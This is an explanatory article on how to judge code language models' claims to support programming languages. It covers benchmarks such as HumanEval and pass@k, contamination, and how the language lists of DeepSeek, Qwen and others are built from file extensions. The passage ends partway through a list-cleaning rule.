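# How to judge whether a code language model supports a programming language

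## Code models and how their ability is tested

A code language model is a computer program that writes and edits source code, usually in answer to a request in ordinary English. Developers often state how many programming languages a model supports. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek's model supports 338 languages and gives test scores for 14. The Qwen team at Alibaba, another Chinese company, lists 358 languages for its Qwen3-Coder models.

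The 338 languages are DeepSeek's claimed list. A claimed list is the set of languages a developer says its model supports, whether the developer names them all or gives only the total. The 14 are the evaluated set, the languages in which someone has tested the model's output and reported a separate score. How much a reader can conclude about a language that is on the claimed list but outside the evaluated set depends on where a model's ability comes from and what a test score measures.

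### What a model learns from

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word, a bracket or a run of spaces. The model computes how likely each possible next token is, given the tokens so far. The surrounding software picks one, appends it and repeats the step until the text is complete. Developers train the model by running it over a very large body of text, the training corpus, and gradually adjusting it so that its predictions fit that text better. Its ability in a language such as Python or Rust comes from the code in that corpus and the manuals and forum answers that discuss the language, rather than from rules that developers programmed into it.

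DeepSeek-Coder-V2 is a fairly typical code model. Its developers trained an existing general model on another 6 trillion tokens, of which 60% were source code, 30% ordinary text and 10% mathematics. Most of the code came from public projects on GitHub, a website where many programmers store and share their work. The developers then trained the model in shorter rounds on requests paired with good answers and on programming problems with tests, so that it would follow instructions instead of merely continuing a text.

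A corpus of this kind is uneven because people publish much more code in some languages than in others. *A Taxonomy of Programming Languages for Code Generation* (Raihan, Newman and Zampieri, 2026) counts the tokens in each of 646 languages after merging seven large code collections and removing exact duplicates. Twelve languages held 74.6% of the 7.63 trillion tokens, and Python alone held 20.2%. The 463 languages with the least code together held 1.0%, an average of roughly 160 million tokens each. Python had more than nine thousand times that average. The merged pool only approximates any particular model's training data, because developers rarely publish their exact mix and may give rare languages extra weight, although doing so adds no new code.

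Some languages have little public code because they are new. Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, counted public GitHub projects in July 2025 and found 21.5 million for Python, 22,200 for Racket (a language in the Lisp family) and 400 for MoonBit, whose compiler became available only in December 2024. Other languages have little public code because they belong to a single company, which designed them for its own use and keeps the programs private. A language with little public code can still be important. Raihan and colleagues place Ada and COBOL in their bottom group, though both have been used for decades.

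Less code gives a model less to learn from. How far its ability suffers is something that only a test can settle.

### One test from start to finish

The usual way to test a code model is to run the code it writes. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) set this pattern with HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python problems. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Researchers at OpenAI wrote the problems by hand to measure Codex, an early code model. In OpenAI's dataset record (2022), each problem has an identifier, a prompt, a reference solution, a set of tests and the name of the function the tests should call.

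The prompt is the only part that the model receives. It opens with a function signature, the line of code that fixes the function's name and its inputs, and continues with a description in English and often a few examples. In one HumanEval problem the function takes a list of whole numbers and must add up the odd numbers that stand in even positions. The examples make clear that positions count from zero: the list [5, 8, 7, 1] should give 12, because 5 and 7 stand in positions 0 and 2 and both are odd. The model has to supply the rest of the function. One line is enough:

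```
return sum(x for x in lst[::2] if x % 2 == 1)
```

A test harness is the software that prompts the model, extracts its code, compiles or runs it, and applies the tests. Extraction can be fiddly because a chat model tends to wrap its program in explanation; Zhu and colleagues told the models to return the finished function inside a marked code block. The harness then passes the program to a Python interpreter inside a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the machine, because nobody has checked the program and it might delete files or open network connections. In a language such as Java or Rust, a compiler has to translate the program first, and if the compiler rejects it, the program fails before any test runs.

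Each unit test then calls the function with a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per problem, and a program must pass them all. OpenAI's *human eval*, the harness for this benchmark, records each program as "passed", "timed out" or "failed".

Suppose the model leaves out the condition about odd numbers and writes `return sum(lst[::2])`, which adds up every number in an even position. This returns the right answer for [5, 8, 7, 1], which is 12, and for [3, 3, 3, 3, 3], which is 9. For [30, 13, 24, 321] it returns 54 instead of 0. A program must pass every test to get credit, so this one fails.

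Unit tests replaced an older method, which scored a program by how closely its text resembled a reference solution. Two correct programs can look quite different, though, and a wrong program can differ from a correct one by a single character. When Chen and colleagues computed a standard resemblance score for Codex's programs, the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily.

The forgetful program also shows a weakness of unit tests, because it would have counted as correct if the benchmark had contained only the first two lists. A later version called HumanEval+ adds about 764 tests to each problem to address this, according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026). A pass means only that the program behaved correctly on the tested inputs. The code may still be slow, insecure or hard to read.

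### From single runs to a score

A model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, because the software usually picks tokens partly at random. On the problem above, the largest Codex model had a 0.17 probability of succeeding in a single attempt. The probability was 0.9 for an easier problem, adding one to every number in a list, and 0.005 for a harder one, decoding a scrambled string.

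The standard measure, pass@k, handles this by asking how likely it is that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. The tester generates n programs for a problem, where n is at least k, and counts the number c that pass. The estimate for that problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

and the benchmark score is the average over all problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs that are all wrong. The fraction is thus the chance that a random handful of k programs contains no correct one. If fewer than k programs are wrong, no such handful exists, and the estimate is 1.

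Take a benchmark of three problems, with ten programs for each:

| Problem | Correct programs out of 10 | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 3 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| C | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average | | 0.43 | 0.64 |

For problem B at k = 5, there are C(7, 5) = 21 ways to pick five wrong programs and C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick any five, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. A simpler method uses the success rate of 0.3 to compute 1 − 0.7⁵, which gives 0.83. Chen and colleagues warn against this method because it is biased and gives estimates that are too low on average.

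When k = 1, C(n−c, 1) is n − c and C(n, 1) is n, so pass@1 = 1 − (n−c)/n = c/n, the share of programs that passed.

The choice of k greatly affects a model's pass@k score. Codex scored 28.8% at pass@1, 46.8% at pass@10 and 72.3% at pass@100. The pass@100 score applies to a user who can generate a hundred programs and has the tests to find a good one. Most people asking for code in an unfamiliar language have no such tests, so pass@1 is the relevant score for them.

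Most developers report pass@1, but *PythonSaga* (2024) points out that the number of programs generated per problem to calculate it varies widely. The test of StarCoder, another code model, used 200 per problem for open models and 20 for models accessed over the internet. Zhu and colleagues generated one program per problem by always taking the most likely next token, a method known as greedy decoding, so each problem counts as either 1 or 0. Their model's 90.2% in Python corresponds to 148 of 164 problems, and a lead of two percentage points would amount to about three problems.

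That 90.2% is a per-language score, meaning a result for one programming language. The same model scored 52.5% on versions of the same problems in Bash, the language of the Unix command line. An average over several languages would have hidden this difference. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), for instance, gives a single figure of 88.23 for MultiPL-E, a benchmark that spans many languages. That figure adds no language to the evaluated set, because readers can't tell from it how the model did in any one of them.

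### Larger tasks and leaked answers

*Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models score 95% or more on HumanEval, and that most of the remaining errors stem from flaws in the dataset. A high HumanEval score in Python is therefore now poor evidence that one strong model is better than another. Developers have largely moved to other tests. The scores that *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) lists for recent Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot models come mostly from command-line work and repairs to existing software.

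Those repairs are repository-level tasks (a repository is a project's code together with its history), while HumanEval's tasks are function-level. A HumanEval prompt contains everything the model needs, and the answer is a few lines long. In a repository-level task, the model starts from an existing project with many files and has to make a change, such as fixing a bug a user reported. It has to find the right place and edit one or more files without breaking the rest, and running the project's own tests shows whether it succeeded. The best-known benchmark of this kind, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks, all from 12 Python projects.

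Success at one level does not guarantee success at the other. In 2024 DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 90.2% of HumanEval in Python but only 12.7% of the original SWE-bench. The best models have since closed most of that gap, at least in Python. Michels and colleagues record a score of 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The same model's reported score was lower, at 80.0%, on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark that covers several languages and is meant to be harder to memorise.

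Memorisation is a concern at both levels. If the training data contains test tasks or their solutions, which is called contamination, a model can score well by recall. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes several ways this can happen. Developers who scrape the web for training data may also collect the benchmark's files, or blog posts and teaching material that work through its problems. They may train on question sets that resemble the benchmark, or deliberately include its items to raise a score. Paraphrased and translated tasks count as contamination too.

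Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand because GitHub already held solutions to many published problems. This gave less protection once HumanEval itself was public. SWE-bench Verified has had a similar problem. Michels and colleagues write that OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after every leading model it tested could reproduce either the reference fix or word-for-word details of the problem.

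Testing a model only on material newer than its training data reduces the overlap between the two but doesn't eliminate it. *BenchChecker* (2026) examined 580 projects that first appeared on GitHub in the last three months of 2023, a period that overlaps little with the stated training data of the three models it studied. Depending on the model, its method still flagged between 68 and 82 of the projects as probably present in training, because new projects reuse old code.

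Contamination may also distort comparisons between languages. Solutions to a Python benchmark probably circulate mostly in Python, so contamination may inflate a model's Python score more than its Racket score. Part of the gap may therefore reflect leaked answers rather than skill.

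## What it can mean to support a programming language

A support claim is a developer's statement that a model supports, is fluent in or is proficient in a number of programming languages. Developers have no shared definition of "supports". A developer may mean only that the training corpus contained some files in the language, while a reader may expect the model to write working code in it. The table lists six possible meanings, from weakest to strongest, with the evidence that would establish each.

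| What "supports" may mean | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|
| The training data contained files in the language | The developer's breakdown of its corpus by language |
| The tool accepts such files | The tool's documentation, or a trial with one file |
| The output usually parses | A parser's verdict on a large sample of generated programs |
| The output passes tests on short tasks | A per-language score |
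| The output works in real projects with current libraries | Results on repository-level tasks in that language, with recent library versions |
| The developer will keep it working | A published commitment with an end date |

A program parses if it follows the grammar of its language, so that a compiler or interpreter can work out its structure.

Each meaning usually requires more than the one above it, and some real cases meet one but not the next. The order is only approximate, because a tool can accept files in a language that its model was not trained on.

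### From a file in the corpus to working code

A company can increase the share of file types its coding tool covers by lifting a restriction, whether or not the underlying model has improved. Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, has a feature that reviews pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. The feature did not cover C++ until April 2025, although the models behind Copilot had almost certainly trained on C++, which is among the most common languages in public code. GitHub (2025) added C++ along with C, Kotlin and Swift, and after that the feature covered more than 90% of the file types typically found in pull requests. Two weeks later, GitHub opened it to every language (*Copilot Code Review now supports all languages in public preview*, 2025).

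A tool may accept requests for code in a language even when its model can barely write a valid program in it. Any chat assistant will accept a request for code in Gleam or MoonBit, two young languages with little public code. When Giagnorio and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on HumanEval problems, it scored 91.2% in Python, 12.6% in MoonBit and 7.6% in Gleam. Syntax errors typically made up less than 10% of the failures in better-documented languages but were a much larger problem in MoonBit and Gleam.

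Models sometimes write a program in the wrong language. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026) found that this was the second most common error, after syntax errors, and that these programs were most often in Python. Letting the models read a compiler's error messages and try again cut syntax errors by 75.5% and wrong-language answers by 43.6%. Whether output usually parses therefore depends on the tooling around the model as well as the model itself.

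Code that parses may still not compile. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) attributes most compilation errors in C, C++, Java and Rust to missing imports and incompatible parameter types. In one C++ example, GPT-4.1-mini used the integer type `uint32_t` but left out the line that makes it available, so the compiler rejected the program even though its grammar was correct.

Successful compilation is also stronger evidence that a program is sound in some languages than in others. *Holistic Evaluation of State-of-the-Art LLMs for Code Generation* (2025) recorded no compile-time errors in Python or JavaScript for any model it tested, while several models had trouble with Go. Python and JavaScript leave most checks until the program runs, so the absence of compile-time errors in those languages is weak evidence.

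Most of GPT-5's Haskell programs compiled, but fewer than half passed their tests. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) reports that 24.28% did not compile, 42.34% passed, and the remaining third compiled but did not pass.

The gap between short tasks and real projects was even wider for the smaller version of DeepSeek-Coder-V2 than for the full-sized one. Zhu and colleagues report that it solved 81.1% of HumanEval in Python and none of the SWE-bench tasks. Newer models do far better on such tasks, but every model's training data has a cut-off date. DeepSeek collected GitHub projects created before November 2023, so the model could learn little from them about libraries that appeared or changed later. A tool can make up for this by putting current documentation in the prompt.

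A tool can also work well in real projects and then be discontinued. Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, used its assistant Amazon Q Developer in several code editors to write and debug code. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer end-of-support announcement* sets April 30, 2027 as the end of support for the editor plugins, with critical bug fixes until then.

A commitment to support a product is of little use without a date. In May 2026, Google told organisations in *An important update transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI* (2026) that it would continue to support its assistant, Gemini Code Assist. Google Cloud now lists October 9, 2026 as the last day for new Standard and Enterprise subscriptions, and organisations will no longer be able to renew monthly subscriptions after December 31, 2027. Google was not dropping a particular language, but users lose support for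 their language when the product is discontinued.

### Why training on a language is not enough

Many support claims rest on the inference that a model supports a language because its developer trained it on that language. This holds if "supports" means only that the corpus contained the language. A conclusion about the model's output requires four more premises: the corpus contained enough code in the language, the code was good, later training preserved the resulting ability, and that ability is sufficient for the user's purpose.

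*DeepSeek-Coder* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives a detailed breakdown of how much data in each language was used to train the predecessor of DeepSeek-Coder-V2. The corpus held 120.68 gigabytes of Python, 0.09 of Racket and 0.01, or about a thousand files, of MATLAB, a language for numerical work. All three count equally towards the 87 languages in which, according to the paper, the models "exhibit proficiency".

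It is hard to say how much training code is enough, because the amount of code in a language is only a loose guide to how well a model writes it. The same corpus contained more than twenty times as much shell script as Rust (13.92 gigabytes against 0.61). But when Zhu and colleagues later tested the largest model in that series on versions of HumanEval, it scored 43.0% in Bash, a shell language, and 68.6% in Rust. Part of the difference may come from the problems, which are poorly suited to a shell language.

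A model can also have some ability in a language that its developer doesn't list. Neither Swift nor D is among the 87, yet the same model scored 61.4% in Swift and 31.4% in D. It may have learned them from snippets in forum posts and project documentation, which were also in the corpus. Training on other languages may also have improved its ability in these two, an effect called transfer.

Many of DeepSeek's quality filters examined only surface features of a file. For DeepSeek-Coder-V2, the developers discarded files whose lines averaged more than 100 characters and files in which letters made up less than a quarter of the text. These rules remove a lot of machine-generated data, but they don't test whether a program works. The rule on letters might also remove good code in a language such as APL, which programmers write largely in symbols. For the earlier model, Guo and colleagues also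 used a compiler and a quality model to remove code with syntax errors or poor readability. Such checks are harder to apply to a rare language, because a developer may have no working compiler set up for it.

DeepSeek tested whether its new corpus was better than the old one by training one small model on each, with the same number of tokens, and comparing their scores in eight languages. The average rose from 26.7% to 31.2%. Java stayed at 31.7%, and Bash fell from 9.5% to 6.3%, a difference of only about five problems. All eight languages were already in the old corpus, so the experiment provides no evidence about any of the roughly 250 languages that the new one added.

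Later training can erode what a model has already learned. Zhu and colleagues compared the chat versions of DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and the general model it was developed from. On two tests of factual knowledge, scores fell from 86.7% to 82.3% (TriviaQA) and from 53.4% to 47.5% (NaturalQuestions). The smaller version of DeepSeek-Coder-V2 showed similar losses, which they attribute mainly to the relatively small amount of web text in training. These results concern general knowledge, so they are only indirect evidence about programming languages, but a rare language could plausibly suffer in the same way if later training concentrated on popular ones.

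Whether the remaining ability is enough depends on the user. If a model gets about half of its short Bash scripts right, a programmer who knows Bash may find it useful, because correcting a script can take less time than writing one. But someone who can't read Bash and runs the scripts on a company's servers could do serious damage. A list of supported languages doesn't reflect this difference between users.

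### How DeepSeek came to claim 338 languages

The DeepSeek-Coder-V2 paper moves from training data to ability by changing its wording. The introduction says that the corpus "expands from 86 to 338 programming languages" (the earlier paper's own count was 87), while the list of contributions says that the model "supports 338 programming languages". The abstract and conclusion also use both numbers for the languages the model supports.

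The section on data collection shows how a language got onto the list. The developers gathered public code from GitHub, filtered it, removed near-duplicates and were left with code in 338 languages. In the next sentence, they refer the reader to an appendix for "the list of supported programming languages". They mention no test that a language had to pass and no minimum amount of code. The claim is therefore well supported if "supported" only means that the training data included the language. For most of the 338 languages, the paper offers no direct evidence of anything stronger.

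Zhu and colleagues describe competing models more carefully. They say StarCoder2 was trained on a dataset "spanning 619 programming languages" and likewise describe Codestral's 80-odd languages as part of its training data. If including a language in the training data were enough to support it, StarCoder2 would support nearly twice as many languages as DeepSeek-Coder-V2.

On the model's download page, DeepSeek repeats the abstract's sentence about expanded support and links to a list of "supported programming languages", but doesn't explain that the 338 languages are the ones in the training corpus.

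### The developers' case

Developers can make a reasonable case for publishing long lists of supported languages. A list gives readers some information about the training data, which many companies keep secret. People who read technical papers know how language models work and are unlikely to take a list as a guarantee. Because of transfer between languages, it is reasonable to expect a model to have some ability even in a language with little training data. Testing hundreds of languages also takes a lot of work, because each needs a working compiler or interpreter, a set of tasks and someone who can check that the tests are right.

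A list of the languages in a model's training data is useful to someone who uses a niche language, and more useful if the developer also publishes the amount of data for each, as DeepSeek did for its first model. A list of names alone doesn't distinguish MATLAB, with a thousand files, from Python, with 75 million. Developers could also write "trained on" instead of "supports", which would give the same information without implying anything about the quality of the output.

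Specialists probably discount such claims, but people who have read only a download page also see the numbers. In other software, "supported" often means that a feature works. GitHub's *About supported languages* uses the word this way for features such as code scanning, which are available for only some languages. A reader might understandably make the mistake of assuming the word means the same thing for a language model, and the developer could easily prevent this.

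Transfer between languages justifies some optimism about untested ones, as DeepSeek-Coder's result in Swift suggests, though GPT-4o did poorly in Gleam and MoonBit despite its skill in Python. But transfer is an awkward defence of a list based on training files. If ability comes largely from related languages, then a language's resemblance to well-covered ones matters more than whether the corpus included a few of its own files. By that reasoning, DeepSeek-Coder's list should have included Swift.

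The work involved in testing is a good reason to leave many languages untested, but developers can easily list the ones they haven't tested. Some checks also take less work than a full benchmark. Where a parser exists, a developer can have the model generate a few hundred programs and count how many parse, without writing any tests.

### What coding assistants say in their documentation

Google separates tested from untested languages in its documentation for Gemini Code Assist. It says that its models can often help with a wide variety of languages, but that there are too many to test them all equally. It therefore lists 22 that it has "verified", including Python, Rust, MATLAB and Lua. This is more informative than a single long list, but the page gives neither scores nor the standard a language had to meet, so readers can't tell whether Lua passed comfortably or only just.

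Amazon's documentation grades languages by the training data behind them. AWS's *Supported languages for Amazon Q Developer in the IDE* names 18 programming languages with "the most support" for inline suggestions, the code that appears as a programmer types. It then says that the assistant "also supports" Ruby, Shell and Scala. Other features have lists of their own:

- Code review covers Ruby and Scala but leaves out Rust, which is in the top group for inline suggestions.
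- Unit test generation covers only Python and Java.
- Some entries for code review stop at a particular version, such as Java 17 or Go 1.18, which dates from March 2022.

AWS says in the documentation for its European cloud that some features work with any programming language and that quality varies with the language's popularity.

Much of this detail is missing from Amazon's simpler pages. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer FAQs* give a plain list of 15 languages for conversations with the assistant. The list includes Ruby and Scala but omits Swift and Dart, which are both in the top group for inline suggestions. Amazon is directing these customers to Kiro, whose *Common questions* are even less specific. They say that the supported languages include, but are "not limited to", 18 examples, among them the data formats JSON and YAML, so the list doesn't exclude any language or rank the ones it names.

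GitHub describes Copilot's language support in general terms. Its *Application card* for Copilot's inline suggestions says that quality depends on the volume and diversity of training data in each language. The card gives JavaScript as an example of a well-supported language and warns that the tool may not cope with "obscure programming languages". GitHub tests candidate models on several programming languages before release, but the card includes no scores for individual languages. The *Application card* for Copilot Chat gives similar warnings and adds that the tool may struggle to write commit messages (short descriptions of a change) for recently developed languages. Someone who works in Elixir or Fortran would have to guess how well Copilot supports their language.

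All three companies thus admit that quality varies by language, though none of these pages includes a measurement of it. Support is also hard to judge because the assistant and the model are separate. Kiro's users can choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and several developers of open models, and by default the software selects from a mix of models. Copilot Chat lets organisations connect a model from an outside provider, and GitHub warns that suggestions may then vary with that model's "training coverage". A statement that the assistant supports Scala can't be equally true of every model a user might select, unless it means only that the assistant accepts Scala files.

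### When a developer publishes no list

Many developers of leading models don't publish a list of supported languages, so outsiders have no support claim to check and can't calculate what share of the claimed languages anyone has tested. They usually can't find out how much code in a given language the model was trained on either.

Anyone with access to a closed model can still judge its output by checking whether its programs parse, running them against tests and trying the model on a real project. Zhu and colleagues did some of this with their competitors' closed models and found that GPT-4o scored 80.1% in Rust, 64.6% in Racket and 60.9% in D. The Racket score gives a Racket programmer better evidence than a list that included Racket would have. It applies only to the version they tested, because a company can replace or withdraw a model it runs on its own servers.

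## What published lists count as a language

In the README for Qwen3-Coder, Qwen claims support for "358 coding languages" and lists them all alphabetically, without grouping. Nothing in the list distinguishes Python from MiniD, a scripting language for which Raihan and colleagues found five files in seven large code collections. The list also includes Public Key, which is a file type for a kind of encryption key, not a language.

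How much of a claimed list anyone has tested depends partly on how many of its entries are languages at all.

### Sorting Qwen's 358 entries

The table sorts the entries by a simple rule: each one belongs in the first row that fits it, starting from the top.

| Kind of entry | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Not a language: keys, logs, program output, plain text, libraries | 8 | IRC log, NumPy, ObjDump, Public Key, Python traceback, Raw token data, ShellSession, Text |
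| Markup, data, template or configuration format | 81 | CSV, SVG, JSON, Markdown, YAML |
| Esoteric language, designed as a joke or a puzzle | 5 | Befunge, Brainfuck, Dogescript, LOLCODE, Omgrofl |
| Domain-specific language, made for one product, platform or task | 148 | SQL (databases), GLSL (graphics), LilyPond (sheet music) |
| General-purpose programming language | 116 | Python, C, Rust, Haskell, Ada |

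Some entries could go in more than one row. A Dockerfile gives the steps for packaging a program, but many programmers think of it as configuration. Elm is a complete programming language that people use only for web pages. Names can also be misleading. PigLatin sounds like a joke but is the query language of Apache Pig, a tool for processing large datasets. Classifying such entries differently would change the counts somewhat, but roughly a quarter of the list (89 entries here) would still be formats or things that aren't languages.

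Qwen's broad count is partly defensible, because its README uses the term "coding languages" rather than "programming languages", and people do ask models to write HTML and YAML. Tracebacks, the error reports that Python prints when a program crashes, are also useful for training a model to fix bugs, but that is a poor reason to include them in a total that readers will compare with other developers' totals.

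Several names on the list are out of date. It includes "Nimrod", renamed Nim in 2014, and "Perl6", renamed Raku in 2019, but neither of the newer names. It also includes both REALbasic and Xojo, the old and new names of one product. Whoever compiled the list probably started from an old table of names.

The list also has surprising gaps. It leaves out APL and Objective-C, for many years the main language for iPhone apps, yet includes Objective-C++ and Objective-J. Raihan and colleagues rank Objective-C 11th of 646 entries, with 11.4 million files, so scarcity can't be the reason it is missing. A more likely reason is that Objective-C files end in .m, as do files in MATLAB, Mathematica and several other languages, while only Objective-C++ files end in .mm. As with Swift and the first DeepSeek-Coder, a language's absence from the list doesn't mean that the model can't write it.

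Qwen's own totals also differ. The README now opens with Qwen3-Coder-Next, the 2026 model, but still shows 358 languages. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* gives 370, up from 92 for an earlier series, in a passage about code collected from GitHub, so that figure describes training data. The team also built about 800,000 practice tasks by inserting bugs into existing projects, with tests to check each repair. According to the same report, those tasks cover "over nine programming languages".

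### IBM's and DeepSeek's lists

Mishra, Stallone and colleagues (2024), in *Granite Code Models*, list 116 languages for a family of models from IBM. They chose these from more than 300 languages in their initial data, so the length of the list was partly their choice. The list is shorter than Qwen's, and all but two of its names, ANTLR and ASP, also appear there. About twenty entries are markup or data formats, one is Python traceback, and Objective-C++ again appears without Objective-C.

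DeepSeek's appendix has 338 entries, but some languages appear twice. Zhu and colleagues list Jade and Pug separately, though Pug is the newer name for Jade, and they do the same with Bro and Zeek and with Docker and Dockerfile. The list therefore covers at most 335 different things, including Diff (a record of changes to a file) and Objdump (a printout of a compiled program). DeepSeek left out Markdown because it counted Markdown as text related to code, whereas Qwen and IBM both count it as a language.

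A longer list may not contain everything in a shorter one. Prolog and Smalltalk are among IBM's 116 languages but not among DeepSeek's 338. DeepSeek's list also omits D, even though Zhu and colleagues tested their model on that language.

The developers also label their lists differently. Mishra and colleagues write that they trained on code in 116 languages. *Seed-Coder* (2025), which describes a ByteDance model, lists 89 languages as those in the model's GitHub training data. Qwen and DeepSeek call theirs "supported" languages.

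### From file endings to a total

These lists usually begin as a by-product of sorting files. A table maps file extensions to labels, such as .py to Python and .rs to Rust, and the labels that still have files after filtering become the list. Mishra and colleagues assigned languages by file extension alone.

In *The Stack*, Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) describe a large open dataset they built for BigCode, a research collaboration. They gathered the names of 220.92 million GitHub projects and downloaded 137.36 million of them, which contained 5.28 billion different files. The first version covered 30 "programming languages", including HTML, CSS and Markdown, which together made up about a third of the data by volume.

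The next version of the dataset covered 358 languages. According to its information page, BigCode's *The Stack*, the team took its table of file endings from an existing list. The number of languages grew twelvefold, but the dataset only doubled in size, from 3 to 6 terabytes, and some of that increase in size came from accepting more software licences. The added languages therefore contributed comparatively little code.

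GitHub's *About repository languages* explains that the site uses its own table, called Linguist, to display code in colour and to show which languages a project contains. The use of colour explains some of the odd entries, such as error reports and chat logs, which are also easier to read that way. Each entry has a type, such as "programming" or "data". An entry can also belong to a group, and GitHub then counts it under a parent language.

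GitHub doesn't treat every entry in its *Linguist* list as a programming language. According to a 2019 copy of its documentation, Linguist leaves data and prose out of a project's language statistics. Anyone who copies only the names and file endings loses this distinction. Keeping each entry's type wouldn't solve the whole problem, because the same document gives SQL as an example of data, and most programmers would want SQL on a list of languages.

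Sorting by file ending also causes errors that a list of language names doesn't show. In *Some file extensions excluded from the published dataset (Racket)*, flobbit1 reported to BigCode that the Racket portion of The Stack contained no files ending in .rkt, the usual ending for Racket. *StarCoder* (2023), which describes a model BigCode trained on part of that dataset, counts only 4,201 Racket files, while Raihan and colleagues found 197,694 in their merged collection. For Prolog, the counts are 1,023 and 187,485. Prolog shares the ending .pl with Perl, so many Prolog files may have been sorted under Perl. The collections differ in other ways, but a list of languages for either one would include Racket and Prolog.

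A published list can include a format even when filters have removed most of its files. IBM and DeepSeek both list XML, although they discarded files with the text `<?xml version=` near the top, which is how most XML files begin. They made an exception for XSLT, a language for transforming XML.

Even the total for a single dataset can vary. Zhu and colleagues give 619 languages for The Stack v2, as do Raihan and colleagues, while BigCode's information page for the dataset, *The Stack v2*, gives 658. Hugging Face, the company that hosts these datasets, gives 618 for version 2 on its page for version 3. Version 3 has 713 languages in the part intended for training and 770 in total.

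Shared oddities don't prove that one developer copied another's list. For IBM there is direct evidence of a link, because Mishra and colleagues name StarCoder's training data, which came from The Stack, as one of their sources. There is no such statement for Qwen. Its total of 358 matches The Stack's, but the contents differ. lvwerra posted The Stack's list for BigCode in *Languages + Extensions in v1.2*, and seven of the first ten names on it, including APL and ASP, are missing from Qwen's. The two lists may still have a common source, but the matching total doesn't establish that.

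### Ranking languages by the amount of code

Raihan and colleagues merged seven code collections and estimated how much code each language has. The Stack v2 and RefineCode (607 languages) are the broadest of these collections. The others are StarCoder's data (86), The Heap (57), Project CodeNet (55), GitHub Code (32) and CodeSearchNet (6). The researchers labelled files by their extensions, using a table adapted from Linguist, and divided the resulting 646 entries into four tiers.

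| Tier | Tokens per entry | Entries | Share of entries | Share of tokens | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 billion or more | 12 | 1.9% | 74.6% | Python, Java, Ruby |
| Medium | 10 to 100 billion | 49 | 7.6% | 19.0% | Go, Rust, SQL |
| Low | 1 to 10 billion | 122 | 18.9% | 5.5% | Julia, OCaml, Prolog |
| Scarce | Under 1 billion | 463 | 71.7% | 1.0% | Ada, COBOL, Zig |

Raihan and colleagues write that they split every file into tokens and counted them, but each token count in their full table is the number of files multiplied by 10,000. Python, for example, has 154,281,537 files and 1,542.8 billion tokens. A real count could not produce this pattern, because files vary in length and the average differs between languages. The tiers in effect rank languages by number of files, and Python's 20.2% is a share of files rather than of tokens.

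The total of 7.63 trillion tokens is also probably much too high. The three collections whose sizes the researchers give in tokens add up to 2.11 trillion before deduplication, and the other four are too small to make up the difference.

The taxonomy also includes non-languages, as the developers' lists do. Public Key ranks 56th, in the Medium tier, ahead of Elixir, Julia and OCaml. WebVTT, a format for video subtitles, ranks ahead of Haskell, and Raw token data is just above Racket and Prolog. But plain HTML and JSON are missing, although HTML was by far the largest entry in the first version of The Stack. Including HTML would change every percentage in the table.

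Near-duplicates are another problem, because the researchers removed only exact copies. Kocetkov and colleagues found that 38.6% of the permissively licensed files in The Stack were near-duplicates of other files. The share ranged from about 16% for TeX, a typesetting language, to about 55% for CMake, a language for build instructions, so removing near-duplicates could change the ranking.

Raihan and colleagues argue that choices like these affect the exact counts but not the overall imbalance. They are probably right, because Python has more than four thousand times as many files as COBOL, and no plausible correction would close that gap. The tiers are much less reliable for a language near a boundary, or for comparing two languages whose files differ greatly in length.

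### Dialects, versions and frameworks

Removing keys and logs from a list is easy. It is harder to decide when two entries are the same language.

SQL is the most common case. Qwen's list has one entry for it, DeepSeek's has two (SQL and Transact-SQL, Microsoft's dialect), and the list by Raihan and colleagues has six, spread over three tiers. Simple queries work almost unchanged in most databases, and six entries make a list look broader than it is, which are both reasons to merge them. But the dialects differ much more in stored procedures, which are programs that run inside the database. A procedure written in Transact-SQL will usually fail in PostgreSQL, a widely used free database, so a general SQL entry is of little help to someone who has to write procedures.

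The single entry "Assembly" in IBM's list may also cover several incompatible languages, because each family of processors has its own instructions. Raihan and colleagues list Assembly, Unix Assembly and Motorola 68K Assembly separately. All three are in the Low tier, but a merged entry would be in the Medium tier.

File extensions are a poor guide to language versions. Python 2 and Python 3 both use .py, and none of these lists separates them, although many Python 2 programs fail in Python 3. DeepSeek separates Fortran from "Fortran Fixed Form", which is largely an older layout for the same language. But Perl and Perl 6 should have separate entries, because Perl 6 is a different language despite its name.

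A framework or library supplies ready-made code for programs written in a host language. NumPy, for example, is a library for numerical work that people use by writing Python. Raihan and colleagues found only 26 files labeled NumPy, presumably because nearly all code that uses it is in ordinary Python files. There is more reason to list CUDA separately, because it extends C++ for programming graphics processors with syntax that an ordinary C++ compiler rejects. Vue, a framework for web pages, has its own file format that combines HTML, CSS and JavaScript, and a tool has to convert it before a browser can run it.

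### A rule for cleaning a list

The following steps settle most of these cases:

1. Remove keys, logs, program output, plain text and libraries.
2. Move markup, data, template and configuration formats to a separate list. A model's skill with them may matter a great deal to a user, but it requires different tests.
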